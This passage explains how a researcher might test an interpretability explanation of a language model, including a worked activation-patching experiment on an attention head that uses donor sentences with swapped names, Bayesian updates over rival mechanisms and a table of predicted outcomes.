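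They therefore require an explanation to pass four tests. In the first two, the explanation must match the network's internal state after each step, both when the researcher runs it from the beginning and when she runs each step separately from the network's own previous state. In the other two, the network must still give the same output when she replaces everything up to a given step with the explanation's version, and when she replaces only that step.

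Testing the steps separately isn't enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps matches 95 per cent of the time, the whole sequence could be wrong up to half the time. The tests also need a translation between activations and the explanation's symbols. If the translation is too powerful, it could do the computation itself, which is how Sutter and colleagues matched random networks to an algorithm. The plan should therefore limit the translation's complexity and test it on a random network.

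For head 10.4, the researcher could patch in the head's output from a sentence with different names. The original sentence is still "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The first donor sentence is "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a bottle of milk to", where the recipient is Alice, the first person mentioned. The researcher compares each name's score with that of an unrelated name, such as Carol.

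If the head carries the recipient's name, the patch should make "Alice" more likely. If it carries only the recipient's position, the patch should favor "John", the first person mentioned in the original sentence. If the patch merely disturbs later layers, neither name should become much more likely.

Suppose she initially gives each of the two rivals a 35 per cent probability, and that the original ablation test had a 90 per cent chance of passing under one and a 70 per cent chance under the other. These average to the 80 per cent used earlier, so she is now 33 per cent confident that the head copies the name. If "Alice" has a 90 per cent chance of rising under the copying mechanism and a 5 per cent chance under either rival, seeing it rise should increase her confidence from 33 to 90 per cent. This calculation assumes that the two tests are independent given the mechanism.

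If the score of "John" rises instead, the same calculation makes her 92 per cent confident that the head carries a position. But that figure depends on her having considered every serious rival explanation, and she has missed one. The head might normally lower the score of the repeated name. Replacing its output would then raise the score of "John" whether or not the head carries any information about position.

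A second donor sentence separates these two explanations. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a bottle of milk to", Bob is the recipient and the second person mentioned, as Mary is in the original.

| What the head does | First donor (recipient is Alice) | Second donor (recipient is Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the recipient's name | "Alice" rises | "Bob" rises |
| Carries the recipient's position | "John" rises | Little changes |
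| Lowers the repeated name | "John" rises | "John" rises |
| Nothing specific to names | "Mary" falls, no name gains | "Mary" falls, no name gains |

She can register this table with a minimum size for each change and new names in every sentence. She should also allow for a result that fits none of the rows. For example, if "Alice" and "John" both rise with the first donor, the head may do two jobs, and she would need new sentences to test that.
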